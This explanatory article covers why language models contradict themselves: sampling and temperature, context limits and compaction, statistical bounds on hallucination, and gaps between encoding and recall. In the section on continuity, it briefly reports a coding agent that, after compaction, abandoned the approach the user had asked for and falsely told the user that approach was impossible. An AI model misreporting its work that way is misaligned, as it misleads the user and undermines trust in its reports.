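# How training-data gaps and limited context affect the consistency of language models

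## What a language model remembers, and what consistency means

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. So do agents, which work through many steps using tools, for example to run code or read files. All of them fail in ways that puzzle their users. An assistant may confidently give an invented date and then a different one an hour later, stop following an instruction it had followed all morning, or turn from brisk to gushing halfway through a conversation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a global study of over 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most common concern.

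There are two common explanations for a language model's inconsistency. One is that something was missing from the text developers trained it on. The other is that the model can work from only a limited amount of text at a time, so it loses access to parts of a long interaction. Judging either explanation requires knowing where a model gets its information. It has only two sources, its training and the text it is currently working from.

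### Weights and context

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 draws, and an unlucky draw near the start can affect every later one.

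A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours the most likely token. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them all to add up to one. If two candidates have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 69 and 31, and a temperature of 2 to about 55 and 45. Close to zero, the model almost always picks the more likely token. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) reports that low temperatures give accurate but repetitive text, while high temperatures give more variety and more errors. Because tokens are drawn at random, the same model can answer the same question in two different ways.

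The probabilities come from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This teaches it more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model cannot reliably continue without some understanding of how multiplication works. The model learns facts the same way, as a by-product of prediction. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nobody labels the sentences true or false, and the model gets only examples of fluent language to imitate.

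Pretraining produces a base model, which can already act as a crude assistant. If a developer gives it the transcript of a dialogue between a user and an assistant, it writes the assistant's next lines. In post-training, developers train the model further on such dialogues, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies, and this adjusts the weights again. The finished assistant still replies by continuing a transcript.

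A model's weights don't change while it is in use. Its only other source of information is the context, the text it receives for its next reply. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, points out that context can make up for incomplete or outdated knowledge in the weights without retraining, but that models often ignore the text they receive when it conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. In the *KScope* (2025) experiments, supplying a supporting passage raised the share of questions that models answered correctly and stably, across all the datasets and models tested. In a few cases, however, the extra text seemed to confuse a small model, and it guessed more.

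### One turn of a chat

Suppose a user types "Hello, Claude" into a chat window. The application sends the model one request containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of any tools, and the user's message. The model and the sampling software produce a reply, "Hello!", which the application displays and stores. The exchange does not change the model's weights, and the model retains nothing of it.

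When the user then asks for a description of language models, the application sends the first message, the stored reply and the new question together, and the new reply depends on all of that text. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, the interface is stateless, so the developer sends the full history every time. In the guide's example, the first request has 12 input tokens and the second has 30, although the user typed only six new words.

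A developer can also write assistant lines that Claude never produced and include them in the conversation history. The model continues from those lines as it would from its own. It appears to remember the conversation because it is given the transcript, so editing the transcript changes what it appears to remember.

Some services now store the transcript for the developer. OpenAI, whose documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless", offers to keep conversations on its servers. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list a similar feature, message threads, added as a beta on 2 November 2026. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. Even with these features, the earlier text still has to reach the model. When a developer chains replies together, OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens as input each time.

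The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take as context. For current flagship Claude models it is a million, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Few people type that much, but Anthropic's *Context windows* lists what else counts towards the total: the system prompt, tool definitions, the results of every tool call, images, documents, and the reply itself. An agent that reads long files can fill the window in an afternoon. The service rejects a request if the input is too long, so applications shorten the history before that happens. Some drop the oldest messages first, and others use compaction, which replaces the older history with something shorter, usually a summary.

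Even when a conversation fits within the context limit, the model may not receive everything from an earlier turn. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. With older Claude models, Anthropic's servers remove that reasoning from the history when the next turn begins, so the model sees only its previous answer. Newer Claude models keep the reasoning by default. When an assistant appears to remember a preference from an earlier conversation, it is usually because the application has inserted a written note into the context at the start of the new one.

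### Hallucination, consistency and continuity

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from the model DeepSeek-V3. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question and the right answer is 1. Both errors count as hallucinations because the term describes a kind of output, whatever its cause.

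Some researchers use "hallucination" much more broadly. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) count it as a "faithfulness hallucination" when a model writes a whole paragraph although the user asked for one sentence. That puts invented dates and neglected instructions under one name, which is awkward if they turn out to have different causes. The narrow sense, a false statement, is more useful here.

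A language model is consistent if its answers and behaviour are compatible across repeated tries, phrasings and turns. The research literature has no agreed definition. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviews work from 2019 to 2025 and finds many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. It also distinguishes between sending the same prompt many times to compare the outputs and sending paraphrases to see whether the answer changes. Results from the first method depend heavily on temperature, since a high setting makes the model more likely to produce tokens it would otherwise rarely produce and can make it look more erratic than it is in ordinary use.

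Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency separately from its correctness. They run each task several times, score it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the scores over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in five runs out of ten scores 0, and one that succeeds in nine scores 0.64. An agent that succeeds in all ten scores 1, as does one that fails in all ten. Their full set of reliability measures also covers robustness to changed conditions and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. They applied these measures to 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

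Continuity means carrying earlier commitments, instructions and plans forward through an interaction. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) states that a system that asserts something should still hold to it later unless new information changes the situation. For example, an assistant does nothing wrong by dropping a plan after the user changes their mind.

Each of these can fail while the other two hold. A model may follow every instruction yet give the same wrong birth date whenever anyone asks, in any wording. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts an error as "self-consistent" only if fifteen extra answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all mean the same as the model's default answer. When the models in *KScope* answered from their weights alone, they showed one settled answer, right or wrong, more often than conflicting ones.

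A language model can be inconsistent without saying anything false, and this is easiest to find in its decisions. If a shop's agent handles the same refund request ten times, approving it six times and declining it four, it may not have said anything false. But if a model gives two different dates of birth for the same person, at least one must be wrong. Giving the same date every time does little to show that the date is right.

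Continuity can also break on its own. Suppose a user and an assistant agree to plan a holiday by train, and thirty turns later the assistant offers a list of flights. The flights exist, the prices are correct, and rerunning that turn produces the same list every time, but the list doesn't fit the agreed plan. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a real coding session in which continuity and accuracy both failed. An agent settled on a way to do exactly what its user had asked, but went through compaction before it had built anything. It then produced a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

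### Four kinds of training-data gap

"It wasn't in the training data" can mean several things, the simplest being that a fact is absent. A private person's birthday may appear nowhere in the training text, and even a model that predicts well can't work it out, because birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI compares this to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it sees enough labelled pictures, but no number of pictures will teach it to tell an animal's birthday. Many other gaps in the data are harmless. For example, a model can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text, because addition follows a rule.

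Other facts appear in the training data, but rarely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that facts without repeated support in the data, such as one-off details, lead to unavoidable errors after pretraining, while recurring patterns such as grammar do not. How often a fact must appear for a model to answer correctly may also depend on the language of the question. Novikova and colleagues report that 73 percent of the popular datasets for training language models are primarily or entirely English, and they cite studies in which models gave different factual answers to the same question in different languages.

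Events after training leave another kind of gap. The training data may have covered a fact thoroughly before it changed, as when a minister resigns or a software library renames a function. The model's answer is then outdated, but it may well be the same every time, so this kind of gap is unlikely to explain why a model contradicts itself.

Finally, the training data may lack a kind of situation. Rabanser and colleagues note that agents in real use meet conditions that differ from their training, and they test for some of these by making a tool time out, reordering the fields in a database's response or renaming a parameter. In such cases the model lacks practice rather than a fact about the world, so odd behaviour is a more likely result than a wrong date. A very long conversation might be another such situation.

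### Two causal chains and one session

According to the missing-data explanation, a model contradicts itself because its training data has a gap, so it guesses, and an arbitrary guess comes out differently next time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the name "confabulation" for this pattern, in which a model answers without enough knowledge and its answers vary or conflict from one try to the next. Kalai's three birthdays fit it well. But a gap doesn't always lead to a contradiction. The model may abstain, that is, reply that it doesn't know, or it may guess the same way every time. A contradiction can also arise without a gap. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) deals with models that answer a question correctly and then get a paraphrase of it wrong, which suggests that the fact was in the weights.

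According to the limited-context explanation, a model's behaviour changes because its context window fills up and information is lost. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) illustrates this with OpenAI's coding agent Codex working on a bug. The agent reads a file and patches it, a test fails, and by then the history no longer fits in the window, so some of it must be removed. If compaction discards both the decision about the fix and the details of the failed test, the agent may make no further progress. This explanation does not always hold, however. The agent may fail to use information that is still in its context, or lose information without acting any differently. Its behaviour can also change while every relevant fact is still in context. Woolford and Suzuki note that in many user complaints about compaction, the agent still has its plan, instructions and files but treats them differently.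 A change of tone, or persona drift, may occur without any loss of information.

An invented session combines these possibilities. A user is organising a concert with the help of an assistant that can search files and send email. At turn 3 the user asks for the birth date of an obscure composer on the programme, and the assistant gives an exact date. At turn 5 the user writes, "show me every email before you send it", and the assistant agrees. They then work on the hall booking, the budget and the programme notes. At turn 40 the user is checking a proof of the leaflet and asks for the birth date again. At turn 60 the conversation history has grown too long, and the software replaces it with a summary. The assistant still has to send several emails to the performers.

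## Why rare facts lead to invented answers

At turn 3 of the concert session, the assistant gave an exact birth date for an obscure composer. Suppose the date is wrong and the composer's real birthday appears nowhere in the training data. That would explain why the model didn't know the date, but not why it wrote one anyway. Copying other people's mistakes can't be the whole reason, because the model could still invent a date if every sentence in the training data were true.

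Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts text well must sometimes produce false statements. They also proved that the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how often this happens. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know".

### Facts that no pattern predicts

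The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which, like birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala's example is a report that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word should offer "sandwich" after "tuna", and perhaps "salad", because people often write these phrases. But if the same program wrote its own lunch reports, nearly all of them would be false, because there are far more plausible lunches than lunches people actually ate. Pretraining optimises a model to predict text, as the keyboard does, but a chat assistant uses that model to make statements of its own.

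A good predictor in this sense is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 percent chance. Even a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated. A language model is calibrated if statements it gives a certain probability appear in real text about that often, on average. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because if the model gave some group of statements too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, fit this. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training, though picking one of four letters is much simpler than writing a sentence.

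It would be easy to build a model that never writes anything false, by having it answer everything with "I don't know" or only recite documents from a flawless training set. Either model would predict new text badly, because new text will contain birthdays that the training data lacks. A good predictor has to assign some probability to possible dates without knowing which are right.

### What facts mentioned once reveal

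The probability a language model should reserve for facts missing from its training data depends on how much future text will concern them. Nobody can count these facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share of future text, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and eight species appear in the log exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next sighting has an 8 percent chance of being a new species. The estimate comes from treating each logged sighting in turn as if it came after all the others. It would be a new species only if that species appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of eight of the 100 sightings.

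The singleton rate is the share of fact mentions in the training data that concern a fact mentioned exactly once, which Kalai and Vempala call a "monofact". It can differ a lot from the share of facts that are mentioned once. Suppose a text contains 100 birthday mentions, of which 60 concern Einstein, 20 concern ten people with two mentions each, and 20 concern twenty people with one each. About two thirds of the people are mentioned only once, but the singleton rate is 0.20. Based on that rate, an estimated 20 percent of further birthday mentions would concern someone whose birthday the text hasn't given yet.

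In the proof, the errors come from facts the training data never mentions. A perfect learner remembers every fact it has seen, even once, so it doesn't get the singletons (facts that appear only once) wrong. The number of singletons only indicates how many other facts are missing from the data.

### From writing an answer to judging one

Kalai and colleagues connect missing facts to false output by comparing writing with an easier task, a yes-or-no test they call "Is-It-Valid". Half the test items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and the other half are false statements picked uniformly at random. A base model can take this test using the probabilities it already computes. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates per person, so the model accepts a date if it gives it a probability above 1 in 364 and rejects it otherwise.

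A calibrated model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of mistakes on this test. The reason differs slightly for the two kinds of mistake:

- **Accepting a false date.** Each false date makes up 1/728 of a person's share of the test, because false items fill only half of it. But the model accepted the date, so it writes that date with a probability of more than 1/364, at least twice as much.
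- **Rejecting a true date.** Real text gives the rejected true statements some total probability. A calibrated model must give about the same total to everything it rejects. True dates can account for very little of that, since each gets at most 1/364, so nearly all of it goes to false ones. True items also fill only half the test, which again gives a factor of two.

Suppose the training data lacks a person's birthday. The true date can't have influenced the model, so the mathematics is the same as if the date were drawn at random after training. If the model accepts 10 of the 365 dates, it rejects the true date with probability 355/365 and accepts a randomly chosen false one with probability 10/365. These probabilities add up to one however many dates the model accepts, so the model is wrong half the time across the two halves of the test. Doubling that error rate gives one, so when the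 model does give a date for such a person, the date is almost certain to be false.

The proof works for any learning method, and it doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time.

### The bound in numbers

Putting the pieces together gives a minimum error rate, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *W* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of mentions in the training data, and *δ* is the model's miscalibration. The term 2/*W* allows for the two valid replies to each question, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with *N* allows for the singleton rate being only an estimate, and shrinks as the data grows. The version Kalai and colleagues published in 2026 has the same correction terms.

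With a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the size of the data decides whether the bound is of any use:

| Birthday mentions | Correction for sample size | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 10 million | 0.042 | 0.153 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 |

With 100 million mentions, the model must get at least about 18 percent of birthdays wrong. With 100,000, the correction is larger than the singleton rate, so the bound sets no minimum error rate.

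A better proof could not raise the minimum error rate much further, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that comes close to it. The learner memorises every birthday it has seen and picks one of the 365 dates at random for the rest. With 100 million mentions, its error rate is at most about 20.1 percent. It would also contradict itself on the missing birthdays. If it were asked for the same one twice and gave a date each time, the two dates would differ 364 times out of 365.

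The 2023 bound has a similar form, but it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays that is 300/364, or about 0.82, so the older bound gives no minimum in this example. The older bound suits facts like the tuna sandwich, which have far more false versions. Kalai and Vempala suggest that if half of such lunch reports appeared exactly once in the training data, a calibrated model would invent about half of the ones it wrote.

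### How well the premises hold

The assumption that the training data contains no errors sounds the least realistic, but it weakens the theorem's conclusion the least. A model trained on false statements would repeat some of them, which could only add to the errors the theorem predicts.

A bigger worry is that the proof treats mentions as independent draws, whereas real websites copy one another and developers then remove many of the copies. If ten sites carry the same obituary and the developer keeps one, a repeated fact becomes a singleton, although no more birthdays are missing than before. The singleton rate in such data is therefore a rougher guide than the formula suggests. Kalai and Vempala also assume that all unseen statements have the same expected probability. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, the error term in their 2023 bound grows with the number of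 documents, so a large enough collection would make the bound uninformative.

How arbitrary a fact is depends on the question. A person's birthday is close to random, but their birth year isn't. A model trained on text about a composer's teachers or first performances can narrow the birth year to a decade or two, so its guess at the year will be right far more often than the theorem's assumptions imply.

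The error rate is also an average weighted by how often each question appears in the training data, so a question about Einstein's birthday counts heavily. Someone who asks only about obscure composers will see an error rate well above 18 percent.

The theorem is about a base model that answers rather than abstains. It does not count training examples that say "I don't know" as singletons, and the ideal learner abstains exactly as often as the training text does. Kalai and colleagues concluded that developers could not solve most of the problem by removing errors from the training data and adding abstentions. A calibrated model would then abstain more often, but it would still guess whenever the text it imitates would have given an answer.

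Post-training can change this, because developers can train an assistant to abstain whenever it lacks a fact. That makes the assistant a worse predictor of ordinary text, so *δ* in the formula becomes large and the minimum disappears. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that never hallucinates because it answers only with a database of questions and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem therefore explains why a model tends to invent facts after pretraining, but not how much of that tendency remains in a finished assistant, which depends partly on whether its developers reward guessing.

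### Experiments on facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2023 bound using 20,000 true records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They repeated some records more than others and sampled 5,000 for training, which let them vary the singleton rate. They trained a bigram model, about the simplest kind of language model, which picks each entry based only on the one before. It then generated 5,000 records, and any that weren't among the 20,000 true ones counted as hallucinations.

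When Miao and Kearns drew the number of repetitions from a Pareto distribution, in which a few records can dominate, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0 to 45 percent as the singleton rate rose from 0 to 80 percent. The theory's bound allows a hallucination rate well below 80 percent because it subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. With a Gaussian distribution, the singleton rate stayed between 70 and 90 percent, and its link to hallucination was much weaker. Such a narrow range would hide most trends, so this result is only slight evidence against the theory.

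Miao and Kearns also tested calibration separately. They kept the training records fixed but counted some of them twice, beginning with 312, which made the model overconfident about those records. Miscalibration rose sharply, and hallucination fell by up to half, most clearly where singletons were common. When they counted all 5,000 records twice, both measures returned to their original levels because the proportions were unchanged. They suggest that developers who remove duplicates aggressively may want to put some back during post-training.

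A bigram model no longer has the film in its context when it generates a genre, so it can give one film the genre of another by the same director. Some of the 45 percent must come from this weakness, which large models don't share. Miao and Kearns report that models that use more of the preceding text hallucinate less, though the same relationships hold.

They then tested a more realistic model, Google's Gemini. They put more than 1,000 invented statements into its context, all about imaginary people discussing a secret message from a cave, and checked the new statements Gemini produced. Over 100 rounds, hallucination increased as the singleton rate rose from 10 to 90 percent. The Gaussian version again covered only singleton rates of 70 to 90 percent and showed no relationship. But these facts were in the context, and no training took place. The experiment measures how Gemini continues a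 list, which may have little to do with how pretraining stores facts in the weights.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, changed the training data of large models but counted correct discoveries rather than false statements. They trained models from two families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given effects. They tested the models only on results published after the models' original training data ended. Models that had seen more singletons made more discoveries, and this link weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

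This result conflicts with one premise of the 2023 proof. If every unseen statement were equally likely to be true, a model would almost never produce a new true one. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't confirm or rule out. If half of a model's guesses on that frontier are true, it makes one discovery for every hallucination. On their account, the probability that a model assigns to statements it hasn't seen produces both the invented birthdays and the new materials.

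### Errors on facts that the training data repeats

If every fact in some category appears many times, the singleton rate is zero and the bound gives no minimum. This fits capital cities, which models rarely get wrong, but invented references are harder to explain. They are among the best-known hallucinations, and courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot made up. Yet the title of a book or article usually appears in several places, such as the author's website, a CV, indexes and other people's references. Kalai and Vempala therefore concluded that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references.

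Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model's design could also cause errors, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. A model can fail their yes-or-no test because of its design as well as missing data. Their example is the trigram model, a common design in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If "he" and "she" are equally common, this short context makes it wrong at least half the time, however much text it has trained on.

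How often a fact appears in the training data also matters well beyond the difference between once and twice. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models answer factual questions more accurately when more of their pretraining documents are relevant to the question. Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that an entity's popularity predicts whether a model's stored knowledge about it is reliable. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) cites both studies as part of a substantial literature.

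*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Pythia-12B and other models whose training data is public, so it can count directly how often names appear. Accuracy rose with how often an entity appeared, and also with how often the particular name in the question appeared. A model may find it harder to identify a composer by the name on her birth certificate if most writers use her stage name. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asks models who wrote various academic papers. It uses citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in the training data, after checking them against Google search hits and the frequency of the titles in a large text collection. The more citations a paper had, the less often models invented its authors, in every discipline and with every model.

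These are correlations, and well-known facts may be easier for other reasons, such as having been phrased in many different ways. But the correlations are consistent with each other, and they show that rarity is a matter of degree. A model is more likely to recall a fact correctly if it appears five times in the training data than if it appears once, but the model can still easily get it wrong.

One reason may be that a model's weights have limited room for facts. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied an idealised case in which the training data contains every true fact. They proved that if a model retains only *R* nats of information per fact (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and still recognises all the true facts, it must also accept at least a share e^(−*R*) of the false ones. Reducing that share to one in a thousand takes about 10 bits per fact. Even then,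 with 364 wrong dates per person, the model would accept a wrong birthday for roughly one person in three.

Learning rules uses some of the capacity a model needs for storing facts. Xu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented family-tree-like data. It contained basic facts, such as who someone's father is, and facts that follow by rule, such as that a father's mother is a grandmother. Every basic fact was in the training data. They then set the threshold for accepting a fact low enough that all true facts passed, and counted how many false basic facts also passed. With the model's size and the number of facts fixed, more false facts passed when the number of rules rose from 16 to 6,400. Fewer passed with larger models. The data is artificial and Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative, so the results don't show how much spare capacity a commercial model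 has. But they offer a reason why a model might invent an author for a paper that its training data mentions a dozen times.

Frequent facts can also displace rare ones. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) shows how a model can be drawn to a wrong association that is more common in its training data, even when the question's wording points to a different entity. The composer on the concert programme might share a surname with a famous one. The assistant could then give the famous composer's birthday at both turn 3 and turn 40, which would be consistent but wrong. An error like this doesn't require a gap in the data. *When the Wrong Key Wins* notes that the frequency of facts doesn't explain why a model can answer the simpler questions behind a prompt correctly but still choose the wrong entity when the prompt combines them.

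## Facts that are missing and facts that are stored but not recalled

Suppose a user asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis, but the model names another band. The wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the fact is missing from the model's weights or stored there but not recalled. In the second case, the model might give the right venue when asked where Oasis first played, but fail to name the band when given the venue. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) uses this example to separate encoding (having a fact stored in the weights) from recall (producing it when asked).

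The difference matters for consistency because an assistant that has the composer's birth date in its weights may answer one question with the right date and another with a wrong one. The singleton-rate bound doesn't cover such errors.

### Testing encoding and recall separately

Nobody can look up a fact in a model's weights as they would in a database, and many commercial developers keep the weights secret. Calderon and colleagues therefore judged encoding and recall from the models' answers. They used 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. An automated process picked the facts and discarded any that were easy to guess, likely to change or open to more than one answer.

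One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson co-founded Love and Money, a Scottish band. To test encoding, the researchers gave each model the article's text up to his name and asked it to continue. This text names the band's three other founders. In another version, the text ends with a question asking for the bassist. A fact counts as encoded if the model answers correctly in more than half of eight tries on either version.

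To test recall, the researchers removed the article's text and asked the model four questions, two about which bassist formed the band and two about which band Paterson formed. To pass, the model again had to answer every question correctly in more than half of its tries. The researchers ran the questions first without reasoning and then with it. They never allowed reasoning in the encoding test, because a model might use it to work out an answer that its weights don't contain.

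The study tested 13 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without reasoning they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent, and with reasoning 11 to 12 percent. On these figures, few of their errors came from missing facts. Missing facts were much more common in small models. Google's Gemma 3 had failed to encode 85 percent of the facts in its version with 1 billion weights, and 23 percent in its version with 27 billion. Larger Gemma models made a larger share of their errors on facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall.

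The scoring exaggerates the gap between encoding and recall. A model is counted as encoding a fact if it passes one question out of two, but as recalling it only if it passes four out of four. Suppose a model had a 90 percent chance of passing any question, independently of the others. It would appear to encode 99 percent of the facts and recall only 66 percent, even though all the questions were equally hard. Real questions about the same fact aren't independent, which makes the effect smaller, but the scoring rule probably still accounts for part of the gap.

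The results with reasoning are better evidence. Reasoning let models trained for it recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5 to 15 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded. The models had no outside tools, so the extra answers must have come from their weights, either directly or by inference from other stored facts. Reasoning also made the models more consistent. They answered the same question correctly in a larger share of their tries, so the gain didn't come from more varied answers and better luck.

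### Rare facts and reversed questions

The usual explanation for errors on rare facts is that models never stored them properly. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia articles with facts from the least-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Most-viewed fifth | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
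| Gain in recall from reasoning | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

Out of 100 facts from the least-viewed articles, then, the model had failed to encode about 6, and had encoded about 35 that it couldn't recall directly. Extra mentions in the training data may help a model recall a fact as well as store it, but the comparison isn't quite even, because encoding scores so close to 100 percent leave little room to show a difference. Page views are also only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text.

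Reversed questions cause a similar problem. In 2024 Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns a statement in one direction often can't answer a question about it in the other. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article, and 74 percent when the order was reversed. One possible reason is that the model learned to name the bassist when given the band, but not the reverse.

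To check, the researchers asked the same questions with four possible answers to choose from. Reversed questions were then no harder than direct ones, and in 9 of the 13 models they were easier. The researchers concluded that the link is stored in the weights but the models fail to recall it unaided. Multiple choice is a lenient test, though. For example, one question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. One of the four options is Friends Again, which a model can rule out without knowing anything about Paterson. Reasoning cut GPT-5's disadvantage on open reversed questions from 9 points to 2, which gives the researchers' conclusion some further support.

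Changing the wording of a question made no significant difference to overall results in any of 104 comparisons. But overall results would also stay the same if a model got some facts right only with one wording and an equal number right only with the other. A user would notice this pattern as a contradiction.

### Facts outside Wikipedia

Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training data and favour it over other sources. Even its least-viewed articles cover subjects that somebody thought worth writing about. An obscure composer may have no article, and her birth date may appear only in a parish register or an old concert programme. The opening hours of a village shop or a company's internal rules may appear nowhere in the training text. For facts like these, missing data could easily be the main cause of errors, and the 95 to 98 percent figure doesn't apply. Calderon and colleagues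 acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to other sources.

In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a shorter account of the same research, Calderon and Yona (2026) suggest that further gains in accuracy may come more from better use of what models have already encoded than from larger models and more data. That is plausible for encyclopedia facts, but better recall can't produce a date that the weights don't contain. The share of errors caused by missing facts depends heavily on what people ask about.

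The encoding test could also count a fact as stored when the model has only inferred it. A model might infer where a composer studied from a paragraph about her home town and teachers, even if no training document named the conservatory. The researchers tried to exclude guessable answers, and the smallest Gemma model failed on 85 percent of the facts when given the same text, so the text seldom reveals the answer. But larger models both store more facts and infer better, so this comparison can't rule out inference in GPT-5. A cleaner test would use articles about events after a model's training. Correct answers there would show how often a model can use the surrounding text to infer a fact it has never seen.

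### Why reasoning helps with a simple fact

Reasoning helps with a long calculation because the model can work through intermediate steps, but it also helps with questions that need none, such as naming a band. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent with this filler on one set of short factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another.

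A single "Let me think." helped less, probably because each extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers. On the first set of questions, however, the benefit shrank once the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

The content of the reasoning also matters. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly arrived at Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its own list, leaving out the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. It still answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, related facts helped more than filler.

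This may affect long conversations. By turn 40 of the concert session, the context contains the programme notes, which might mention the composer's teachers and first performances. These details could help the assistant recall a birth date it couldn't produce at turn 3. Its answer would then change from wrong to right without anyone telling it the date, unless its earlier answer, still in the context, had a stronger influence.

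Related facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer, because the model generates them itself and may make them up. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts in the model's reasoning. On the first set of questions, 41.4 percent of attempts whose facts were all correct gave the right answer, compared with 26.4 percent of attempts with at least one false fact. On the second set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, which inflates the difference. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

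### When a stronger association wins

A model can have every fact it needs and still choose the wrong answer. In an example from *When the Wrong Key Wins*, a model has to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton. Both men were associated with the record label, but the training data may link it much more closely to Clapton.

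The paper describes this as a competition between two "keys", learned associations that each lead to one answer:

P(right answer) / P(wrong answer) ∝ [P(*r*) / P(*w*)] × [P(question | *r*) / P(question | *w*)]

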